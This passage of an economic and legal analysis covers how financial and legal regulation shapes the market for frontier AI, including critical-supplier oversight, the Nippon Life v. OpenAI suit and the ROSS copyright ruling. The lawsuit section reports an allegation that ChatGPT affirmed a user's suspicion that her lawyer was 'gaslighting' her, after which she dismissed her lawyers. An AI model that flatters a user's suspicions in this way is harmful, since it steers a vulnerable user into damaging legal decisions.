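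Shared standards could reduce duplicated work. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reports that a Bank of England paper on discussions with firms proposed minimum standards for outside AI providers. If banks accepted proof that a vendor met these standards in place of their own questionnaires, the vendor could do the work once, as cloud companies do under FedRAMP. This would help a specialist with four customers only if the standard took less work to meet than four questionnaires.

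### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

A single bank can do little about the risk that a cloud company used by thousands of other banks will fail. In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that, without more direct oversight, reliance on a few such suppliers could threaten financial stability (HM Treasury, 2024). Financial regulators in the EU and Britain can now supervise some suppliers directly.

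| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Law | DORA | Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 |
| Who designates suppliers | The three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets | The Treasury |
| Criteria | Effect of a failure on financial services, importance of the firms that use the supplier, their reliance on it for critical functions, and difficulty of replacing it | Whether a failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, considering how important the services are and which firms use them |
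| Suppliers designated | 19 in November 2025 | Nine by 17 November 2026 |
| Main duties | Supply information, accept inspections and respond to recommendations | Manage risks to the service, test it, report incidents and assess compliance every year |

To designate critical technology providers, the European Supervisory Authorities started from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The 19 companies on their first list sell anything from basic infrastructure to business and data services, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, SAP and Bloomberg. A supplier that refuses to provide information or admit inspectors can face daily penalties of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide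 revenue, for up to six months.

The British rules also date from January 2025, but they bind a company only once the Treasury names it (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). Regulators began overseeing Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle on 13 July 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

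Neither the first European list nor the British one includes OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company whose main business is AI models. *Government announces first critical third party designations* (Financial Institutions News, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee had recommended designating AI providers as well as cloud companies. Google and Microsoft sell frontier models through their clouds, but British oversight applies only to particular services that matter to the whole financial system, so it does not necessarily cover those models.

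Regulators may still reach a laboratory indirectly. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) suggests that European authorities could look at suppliers' suppliers by assessing how the designated companies manage their subcontractors. A cloud company would then have a reason to pass duties to the laboratories by contract, as banks do with the cloud company. Morgan Lewis also observes that some companies that were not designated arguably meet the criteria.

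### Designation as a burden or as approval

DORA makes designated suppliers pay for their own oversight, and the British regulators are asking for views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover their costs (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026)). Even if only large companies can afford these charges, the charges don't protect them from entrants, because a newcomer with a handful of bank customers pays nothing. The charges fall on companies that already matter to the financial system, much as gatekeeper duties under the Digital Markets Act fall on the largest platforms.

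Not all of them are giants. Form3, a London payments technology company founded in 2016, is far smaller than Amazon. If much of the compliance cost is fixed, it could be a heavy burden for a successful specialist but negligible for its larger competitors.

Alternatively, cautious banks may treat designation as a mark of quality and feel safer with a supplier that the Bank of England inspects, even though British rules forbid a designated company to suggest that it has the regulators' approval and banks remain responsible for their own checks. Designated suppliers may in fact be safer, because they have to test their services and share some of what they learn with the financial firms that use them.

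It is too early to see which effect is larger. The designated cloud companies already led their market before designation, so their size is not evidence of what designation did for them. DORA allows a test, because a supplier that is not on the list can ask to join it. If laboratories or smaller cloud companies apply, they presumably expect to gain more in sales than they will spend on oversight. Researchers could also use the European registers of contracts to check whether designated suppliers win business faster than similar companies outside the list. For now, I expect both effects to be small compared with the cost of changing cloud supplier.

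### Concentration in the British survey

The Bank of England and FCA published their latest survey on 26 October 2026. It covers 196 financial firms, 105 of which answered the detailed version, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). About 86 percent used AI, up from 75 percent in 2024, though the regulators warn that the two surveys covered different groups of firms. The earlier shares for cloud and model providers come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

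| Share | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| Most important ("high-materiality") AI systems from outside suppliers | 35% | 53% |
| Three largest cloud providers | 73% | 79% |
| Three largest model providers | 44% | No comparable figure |

Outside suppliers provide a larger share of high-materiality systems than of other systems, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the difficulty of validation kept them away from important work. High-materiality systems make up about 7 percent of the total, which implies that outside suppliers provide about 38 percent of the rest. Checks on vendors have not stopped banks from buying the AI they depend on most. However, these suppliers include specialists and older software companies, so the figures do not measure how much business the laboratories have.

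The cloud share is based on the number of supplier relationships, not their value. A combined share of 79 percent for three companies gives an HHI of at least 2,080, which is high by the American standard. The same calculation for model providers in 2024 gives a minimum of only 645, but both the models and their leading suppliers have changed a great deal since then.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, a newer international survey, found that 76 percent of financial companies used OpenAI's models, 57 percent Google's, 35 percent Anthropic's and 15 percent DeepSeek's. The shares total 183 percent, so the average company used nearly two of the four. A bank with two suppliers can bargain better, but it may use one for writing code and the other for answering customers, with no tested way to swap them.

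The Financial Stability Board, a body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the main economies, also worries that one supplier's failure could affect many banks at once. In November 2024 it named dependence on a small number of outside suppliers among the main ways AI could threaten financial stability. In October 2025 it examined how authorities could monitor this dependence, including how critical each service is and how easily firms could replace it. Oversight aimed at this risk can make a dominant supplier more reliable without reducing its dominance.

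### In-house and open-weight models

Banks can reduce their dependence on outside providers by building their own models, as they have long done for credit scoring and fraud detection. General language models are harder to match. Bloomberg trained a 50-billion-parameter model for finance in 2023, but later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4 did better on several tests of financial text. In the Cambridge survey, 63 percent of financial companies built internal processes on external foundation models, so many in-house systems still depend on an outside AI developer.

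An open-weight model is a compromise. The bank can run it on its own computers, keep customer records in-house and stay on one version until it has tested the next. In the money-laundering example, the bank's experts could retrain the model themselves when they found a fault. But developers of open models seldom publish all their training data, so reviewing that data during validation remains difficult. The bank also gives up the vendor's assurances and has to secure the system itself.

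Scale also affects whether an open model saves a bank money. At the average prices given earlier, an open model saves 57 cents per million tokens. If the extra engineers and testing cost the bank $2 million a year, it needs to process about 3.5 trillion tokens a year to break even. Few banks are likely to process that many. In the British survey, ten firms had 43 percent of all the AI systems, and almost half of the firms had ten systems or fewer.

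A smaller bank can rent an open model from a cloud company, which runs the hardware and may already be one of the bank's approved suppliers. The bank then depends less on an AI lab and more on the cloud company, whose market is already highly concentrated. Open models therefore give the largest banks a real alternative to AI labs, but for other banks they mainly limit what the labs can charge.

### Forecasts for financial AI

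General-purpose tools have spread fastest in work that financial rules cover least. Operations and IT account for about 31 percent of AI systems in the British survey, and no other area accounts for more than 11 percent. The most common agents are for productivity and coding. No more than 9 percent of firms use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, or plan to within a year. The forecasts below run to the end of 2028, and the regulators should have repeated the survey by then if they keep to their two-year schedule.

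| Layer | Conditional forecast | Observations that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for credit decisions and financial crime | If banks remain responsible for checking each tool, specialists, established software companies and banks' own teams will probably supply most of them | Several large banks buy such tools directly from a frontier laboratory, or accept a regulator's approval of a supplier in place of their own checks |
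| General assistants and coding tools | If American guidance on generative AI stays flexible, the laboratories and Microsoft will probably keep most of this business | New rules require banks to inspect training data or keep a model version for years, and banks move to open models as a result |
| Models inside banks' systems | If there is no common standard for AI suppliers, three providers will probably account for more than half of the model relationships in the next British survey | Large banks run open-weight models for much of their important work, or cloud companies make models easy to swap |
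| Cloud services | If oversight remains limited to resilience, the three largest providers will probably keep at least 70 percent of relationships in the same survey | Banks switch in large numbers after the EU's new duties on Amazon and Microsoft take effect |
| Critical-supplier lists | If banks come to rely on AI agents for critical services, the EU or Britain will probably designate OpenAI or Anthropic | Banks buy models mainly through cloud companies that regulators already oversee, or can replace a failed model within hours |

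## Frontier AI under the rules of legal practice

American legal regulators license the people who give legal advice and restrict who may own their firms. No agency approves legal software before it goes on sale. An AI laboratory can therefore sell a model to any law firm, but in most states it cannot buy the firm or advise the firm's clients itself.

### Who may practise law

Anyone may represent themselves, but state bans on the unauthorised practice of law stop people without a licence from representing others or advising them on their particular legal problems. A bookshop may sell a guide to eviction law, but its staff may not tell a tenant that her landlord's notice is invalid.

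Some states hardly restricted legal practice in the 19th century. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, cites an 1842 New Hampshire law that let every citizen over 21 practise. Illinois already had a licensing law by then, which the state's Supreme Court said protected litigants from unskilled representatives. Later in the century corporations began to do legal work without lawyers, and in 1917 Illinois banned them from providing legal services to customers. Capture theory fits the 1917 ban better than Illinois's earlier licensing law, because by 1917 lawyers had corporate competitors to keep out.

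Most states also follow an American Bar Association model rule that bars lawyers from sharing fees with non-lawyers or letting them own part of a law firm. The usual justification is that an outside investor might press a lawyer to put profit before the client. Under this rule, an AI laboratory can charge a law firm a subscription but cannot take a share of its fees.

Legal practice is very fragmented. The largest American law firm takes about 2 percent of national spending on legal services, so the national HHI cannot be much above 200. Ownership limits may add to the fragmentation by keeping out investors who would merge firms, but they are probably not the main cause. England has licensed law firms with outside owners for more than a decade and still has about 9,000 firms. Conflict-of-interest rules, which stop one firm from acting for both sides, limit growth in both countries.

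### The duties of a lawyer who uses AI

In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion is advisory, because each state sets its own rules. Robinson+Cole's *American Bar Association Issues Formal Opinion on Use of Generative AI Tools* lists competence, confidentiality, honesty towards the court, supervision and reasonable fees among the duties the opinion covers.

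To be competent, a lawyer who uses AI must have a "reasonable understanding" of the technology or rely on an adviser who does, according to Foley & Lardner's *ABA Says Lawyers Must Understand AI*. The ABA committee also suggested that lawyers might one day have to use AI to do their work competently. A lawyer must check the output, and needs the client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter. A lawyer who bills by the hour and uses AI to draft a document in 15 minutes may charge for those 15 minutes and the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours saved.

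The committee accepted that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking than a general one, particularly if the lawyer has found it reliable before. This gives providers of specialist tools a small advantage. If a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour and a legal tool saves ten minutes of checking a day, it is worth $50 a day more than a general assistant built on the same model. The advantage disappears if lawyers come to trust the general assistant as much.

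### One model in three settings

Suppose a tenant receives an eviction notice, and the same language model concludes that the notice is defective.

| Who uses the model | Treatment under American rules | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant's lawyer, to draft a reply | Lawful if the lawyer checks the draft and protects the client's information | The lawyer |
| The tenant, who asks a general assistant | The tenant may represent herself, but courts have not settled whether the assistant's answer is unauthorised practice | The tenant loses the case, and may or may not have a claim against the laboratory |
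| A company that sells eviction advice to tenants | Probably unauthorised practice in most states unless a licensed lawyer gives the advice | The company |

Unlike medical device law, the bans on unauthorised practice depend less on a product's stated purpose than on what the service does for a particular person, so a disclaimer protects the provider less. In 1999 a federal court in Texas decided that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for preparing wills and other documents, broke the state's ban. Within months, the Texas legislature exempted software that clearly tells users it does not replace a lawyer.

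Consumer law still limits what providers can claim in their marketing. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered the company to pay $193,000 and barred it from claiming, without evidence, that its service performed like a human lawyer. A general assistant can answer the same questions without making that claim.

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority in England licensed a service of the third kind when it authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that uses a language model to help small businesses recover debts. The model may not propose case law, and named solicitors remain responsible for the work. The licence went to a specialist firm that employs lawyers, and an AI laboratory that wanted one would have to accept the same responsibility.

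### The suit against OpenAI and the New York bill

An American court may soon decide how the bans apply to a general assistant. According to Nippon Life's American insurance company, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and asked her lawyer a year later whether she could reopen it. When he said she could not, she gave ChatGPT their correspondence and asked whether he had been "gaslighting" her. ChatGPT answered that he had. She then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 filings in two lawsuits.

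Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026 for $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. In May OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*). It also argued that Nippon should pursue the people who misuse the chatbot (Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026). The case was still pending in October.

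Kalish points out that Nippon relied on the older Illinois law for unlicensed individuals rather than the 1917 ban on corporations, which seems the obvious fit. OpenAI could therefore win without the court deciding whether a corporation may provide this kind of help. OpenAI also argues that a program that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's other claims require. Nippon replies that the defendant is the company, which trained the program and is responsible for it.

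Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the real failure was in ChatGPT's design, because OpenAI had not built it to refuse when legal information turned into legal practice. If courts or legislators required such refusals, AI labs would lose some consumer business to lawyers and to specialist firms that employ lawyers. Damages alone would instead favor large providers, because OpenAI could easily absorb a $10.3 million judgment that could close a start-up that gave the same answers.

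In March 2026, New York legislators were advancing a bill to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and to let affected users sue. A narrow ban on impersonation would cost any company little to obey, but a ban on tailored answers would matter far more because many people already use AI to get them. Kalish cites two studies in which detection software flagged AI writing in more than 18 percent of filings by people without lawyers, though such software makes mistakes.

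### The laboratories' own terms

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The company said at the time that this did not change how ChatGPT answered legal questions. Anthropic's policy of the same year requires a qualified professional to review legal output before it reaches a consumer, and requires the business to disclose that it used AI. These requirements do not apply to products that businesses sell to other businesses.

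These terms affect specialists more than laboratories. A start-up that builds an eviction adviser for tenants on OpenAI's model has to involve a lawyer or risk losing access to the model, while tenants can put the same question to ChatGPT directly. If a lawyer's review costs $40 per case, the start-up has to charge at least that much to cover it, while competing with a free answer. Harvey and other companies that sell to law firms avoid the problem, because their customers are the licensed professionals. The terms therefore push specialists towards selling to lawyers and leave the consumer market to general assistants.

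An open-weight model would free the start-up from the laboratory's terms in many cases, but not from state law.

### What happened in Utah and Arizona

Utah and Arizona have loosened their entry rules enough to show who enters. In August 2020, Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox that allowed approved organisations to have non-lawyer owners or to let non-lawyers and software provide legal services. Arizona abolished its limits on ownership and fee-sharing from January 2021 and began to license "alternative business structures", firms in which non-lawyers have a financial interest or decision-making power.

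Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025), in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, counted 105 applications and 51 authorised organisations by January 2024. Thirty-seven of the 51 were in the lowest of three innovation categories. Only one was in the highest category, for services without a lawyer's involvement, and that organisation withdrew without serving anyone. Lawyers, their employees or form-filling software under their supervision provided about four-fifths of the 76,216 services. The share provided by non-lawyers and other software, with some involvement by a lawyer, rose from 7 percent of the total by the end of 2021 to 18 percent by January 2024.

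The sandbox then shrank from 39 organisations in 2022 to 11 in 2025, according to *Legal Innovation After Reform* (Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca, 2025). The court had narrowed it in 2023 to services aimed at people who struggle to get legal help. Some companies had never applied because they could use their business model only in Utah. The state has about 1 percent of the American population, so a service that could earn $50 million a year nationally might earn $500,000 there, and would need more states to cover running costs of $2 million a year.

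Arizona's programme grew from 19 licensed firms in 2022 to 136 in April 2025, and a year later it had more than 150 approvals, according to The Washington Times (2026). Most of the entrants are law firms with new investors. Of the 51 licences granted in 2024, 47 went to traditional law firms, two to large companies in other businesses and two to small ones, according to the Arizona Supreme Court's *Annual Report of the Committee on Alternative Business Structures* (2025). The court rejected no applications that year, but many applicants had waited a long time because of a backlog of 79.

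The exceptions include KPMG, the accounting and consulting group. In early 2025 the Arizona Supreme Court approved its application in *Administrative Order No. 2025-43* (2025). The licensing committee had recommended approval on condition that the new firm audit its compliance twice a year. LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, had obtained a licence in 2021, and the legal AI company Eudia opened an Arizona firm in 2025. Licensing let in a large general business and some technology specialists, but technology did not attract most investors. Engstrom and colleagues found a concentration in personal injury law, and Legal Tech News' *5 Years Into Legal Regulatory Reforms in Arizona and Utah* (2025) reports that the entrants could have invested more in new technology.

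### Complaints and the limits on expansion

Cornett and colleagues counted 14 complaints in Utah by January 2024. Nine of them, or one for every 8,468 services, were about a harm the regulators track, such as a wrong legal result. By April 2025 the total number of complaints was 20. The figures suggest that the sandbox was not dangerous, but a client may never discover that advice was wrong, and nobody collects comparable data for ordinary law firms.

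The evidence from Arizona is more troubling. The state bar took action against only two of the licensed firms in 2024. LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026) recounts the newspaper's finding that clients or officials had accused more than a dozen of the firms of harming clients or breaking consumer law. The allegations included making illegal automated calls and misleading accident victims. Natalie Knowlton, one of the Stanford researchers, replied that she had seen no data on whether these firms' clients suffer harm more often than clients of other firms. The Republic's findings are good evidence that supervision is weak, but they don't establish much about outside ownership in general.

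At least half of the firms Arizona had licensed did business in other states, and some worked more like call centres than law firms. In March 2026 the state began to require licensed firms to provide legal services themselves and to serve Arizona at least in part (Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026)). Later that year the court found that an applicant, DMX Partners, had too little connection to the state, although a divided committee had recommended approval.

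Other states are split. Washington's bar association has approved a pilot, but California, Florida, Maryland and Texas have restricted their lawyers' dealings with Arizona's licensed firms. Tennessee decided to keep its ban on non-lawyer ownership (O'Brien 2026, *Tennessee decides against non-lawyer investors owning firms*). An AI laboratory that bought an Arizona law firm could not easily use it to serve the whole country, because it would face different rules in each state, as electric companies did when each town granted its own franchise.

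### Laboratories, Harvey and the publishers

Most legal AI companies therefore sell to lawyers. Harvey, founded in 2022 with early money from OpenAI's start-up fund, built its product on OpenAI's models and added Anthropic's and Google's in 2025. It passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue in August 2025. Because Harvey can send a task to any of the three laboratories' models, none of the laboratories can easily charge it far more than the others do.

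Harvey had more difficulty replacing legal content. American judicial opinions are in the public domain, but a lawyer also needs to know whether later courts have overruled a case. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and LexisNexis sell the best-known citators, the databases that track this. Practice rules require lawyers to be competent and honest with the court, which makes this check valuable and increases demand for the publishers' products, even though the rules don't mention them.

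The publishers compete with Harvey too. Thomson Reuters paid $650 million in 2023 for Casetext, whose assistant CoCounsel ran on GPT-4, and LexisNexis sells its own assistant. In June 2025 LexisNexis agreed to supply case law and citation checks inside Harvey. That year Clio, which makes software for running law firms, bought the legal research company vLex and its library for $1 billion. The 2025 deals suggest that Harvey and Clio both saw good models as insufficient without legal content.

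The laboratories can also sell to lawyers directly. In February 2026 Anthropic released a tool for contract review and other routine legal work, and shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, LexisNexis's parent company, fell by more than 10 percent in a day. The fall reflects investors' fears and is weak evidence of whether law firms changed supplier. Contract review is more exposed to this competition than legal research because it depends mainly on the customer's own documents, while research depends on a complete and current body of law, where the publishers are stronger.

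If specialist providers keep a larger share of the market for legal software than they did of the market for coding products, the reasons are more likely to be legal content, confidentiality and the need to check citations than the bans on unauthorised practice of law.

### The ROSS ruling

Copyright can keep a competitor out of legal research even where practice rules do not. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from judicial opinions. It sold the tool to lawyers, so the rules against unauthorised practice were not an obstacle. It closed after Thomson Reuters sued it for copying Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors place above each opinion.

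ROSS trained its program on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor, each with a legal question and four to six passages labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers took many of the questions from headnotes, and the "great" passages were most often those that Westlaw had linked to the same headnote. The program learned from the memos which passages answer which questions. It showed customers only the text of opinions.

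On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). It held that Westlaw's headnotes were original enough for copyright and that copying 2,243 of them was not fair use. ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. Its advertisements compared the two products, and some law firms had switched.

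Thomson Reuters had refused ROSS a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. Meanwhile, Thomson Reuters had trained its own AI search tool on the headnotes. A publisher in that position can choose its competitors, much as AT&T could when it decided which equipment to connect, though copyright gives the publisher no control over the judicial opinions.

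The ruling concerns a search engine that, as the court stressed, generated no new text. It does not decide whether Westlaw's numbering system is original, because ROSS never argued the point. It binds federal trial courts only in the Third Circuit's territory, mainly Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright where an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The doctrine could plausibly apply to a headnote that closely follows a judge's statement of the law. Madigan (2026), writing from the copyright owners' side in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, expects the court's reasoning to apply beyond the facts of this case.

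If other courts follow the ruling, it may hurt legal research start-ups more than AI laboratories. A start-up's product has almost the same purpose as Westlaw, while a laboratory can argue that its model serves thousands of purposes and replaces no single database. A laboratory can also better afford a licence. The publishers would gain most, because they already own the content.

But the barrier may be getting lower. Thomson Reuters itself argued that ROSS could have trained on the roughly ten million opinions that ROSS already held. If an average opinion is 10,000 tokens long, a model would have to process 100 billion tokens to summarise them all. At the average prices given earlier, that would cost about $70,000 with a closed model and $13,000 with an open one, excluding the cost of generating the summaries. Checking the summaries and keeping the collection current would cost far more,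 and lawyers would still have to trust it. Even so, a start-up today has much less need to copy headnotes than ROSS had.

### Forecasts for legal AI

Utah's pilot ends in 2027, and the court may rule in the Nippon case before then. As in medicine and finance, the forecasts run to the end of 2028.

| Layer | Conditional forecast | Observations that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers' own legal questions | If no appeals court treats a general assistant's answers as unauthorised practice, the laboratories will probably handle far more of these questions than legal specialists do | Nippon wins on its unauthorised-practice claim and other plaintiffs follow, or a large state bans tailored answers and the laboratories make their assistants refuse |
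| Law firms that advise clients | If California, Texas, Florida and New York keep their ownership limits, no frontier laboratory will probably own a firm that serves clients nationwide | One of these states admits outside owners, or a laboratory builds a national practice through contracts with lawyer-owned firms |
| Software for lawyers | If lawyers remain responsible for checking AI output, specialists and publishers will probably keep most spending on legal research tools, while the laboratories gain in contract review | Large law firms cancel specialist products and use general assistants for research, or a laboratory buys a major legal database |
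| Models inside legal products | If specialists can keep switching, most will probably use two or more laboratories' models, with three laboratories supplying most of the market | Open-weight models take over confidential legal work, or one laboratory makes its best model available only in its own legal product |
| Legal content | If courts follow the ROSS ruling, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis will probably remain the two largest suppliers of American legal research | Courts accept training on headnotes as fair use for generative models, or lawyers come to rely on citators that AI has built from public opinions |
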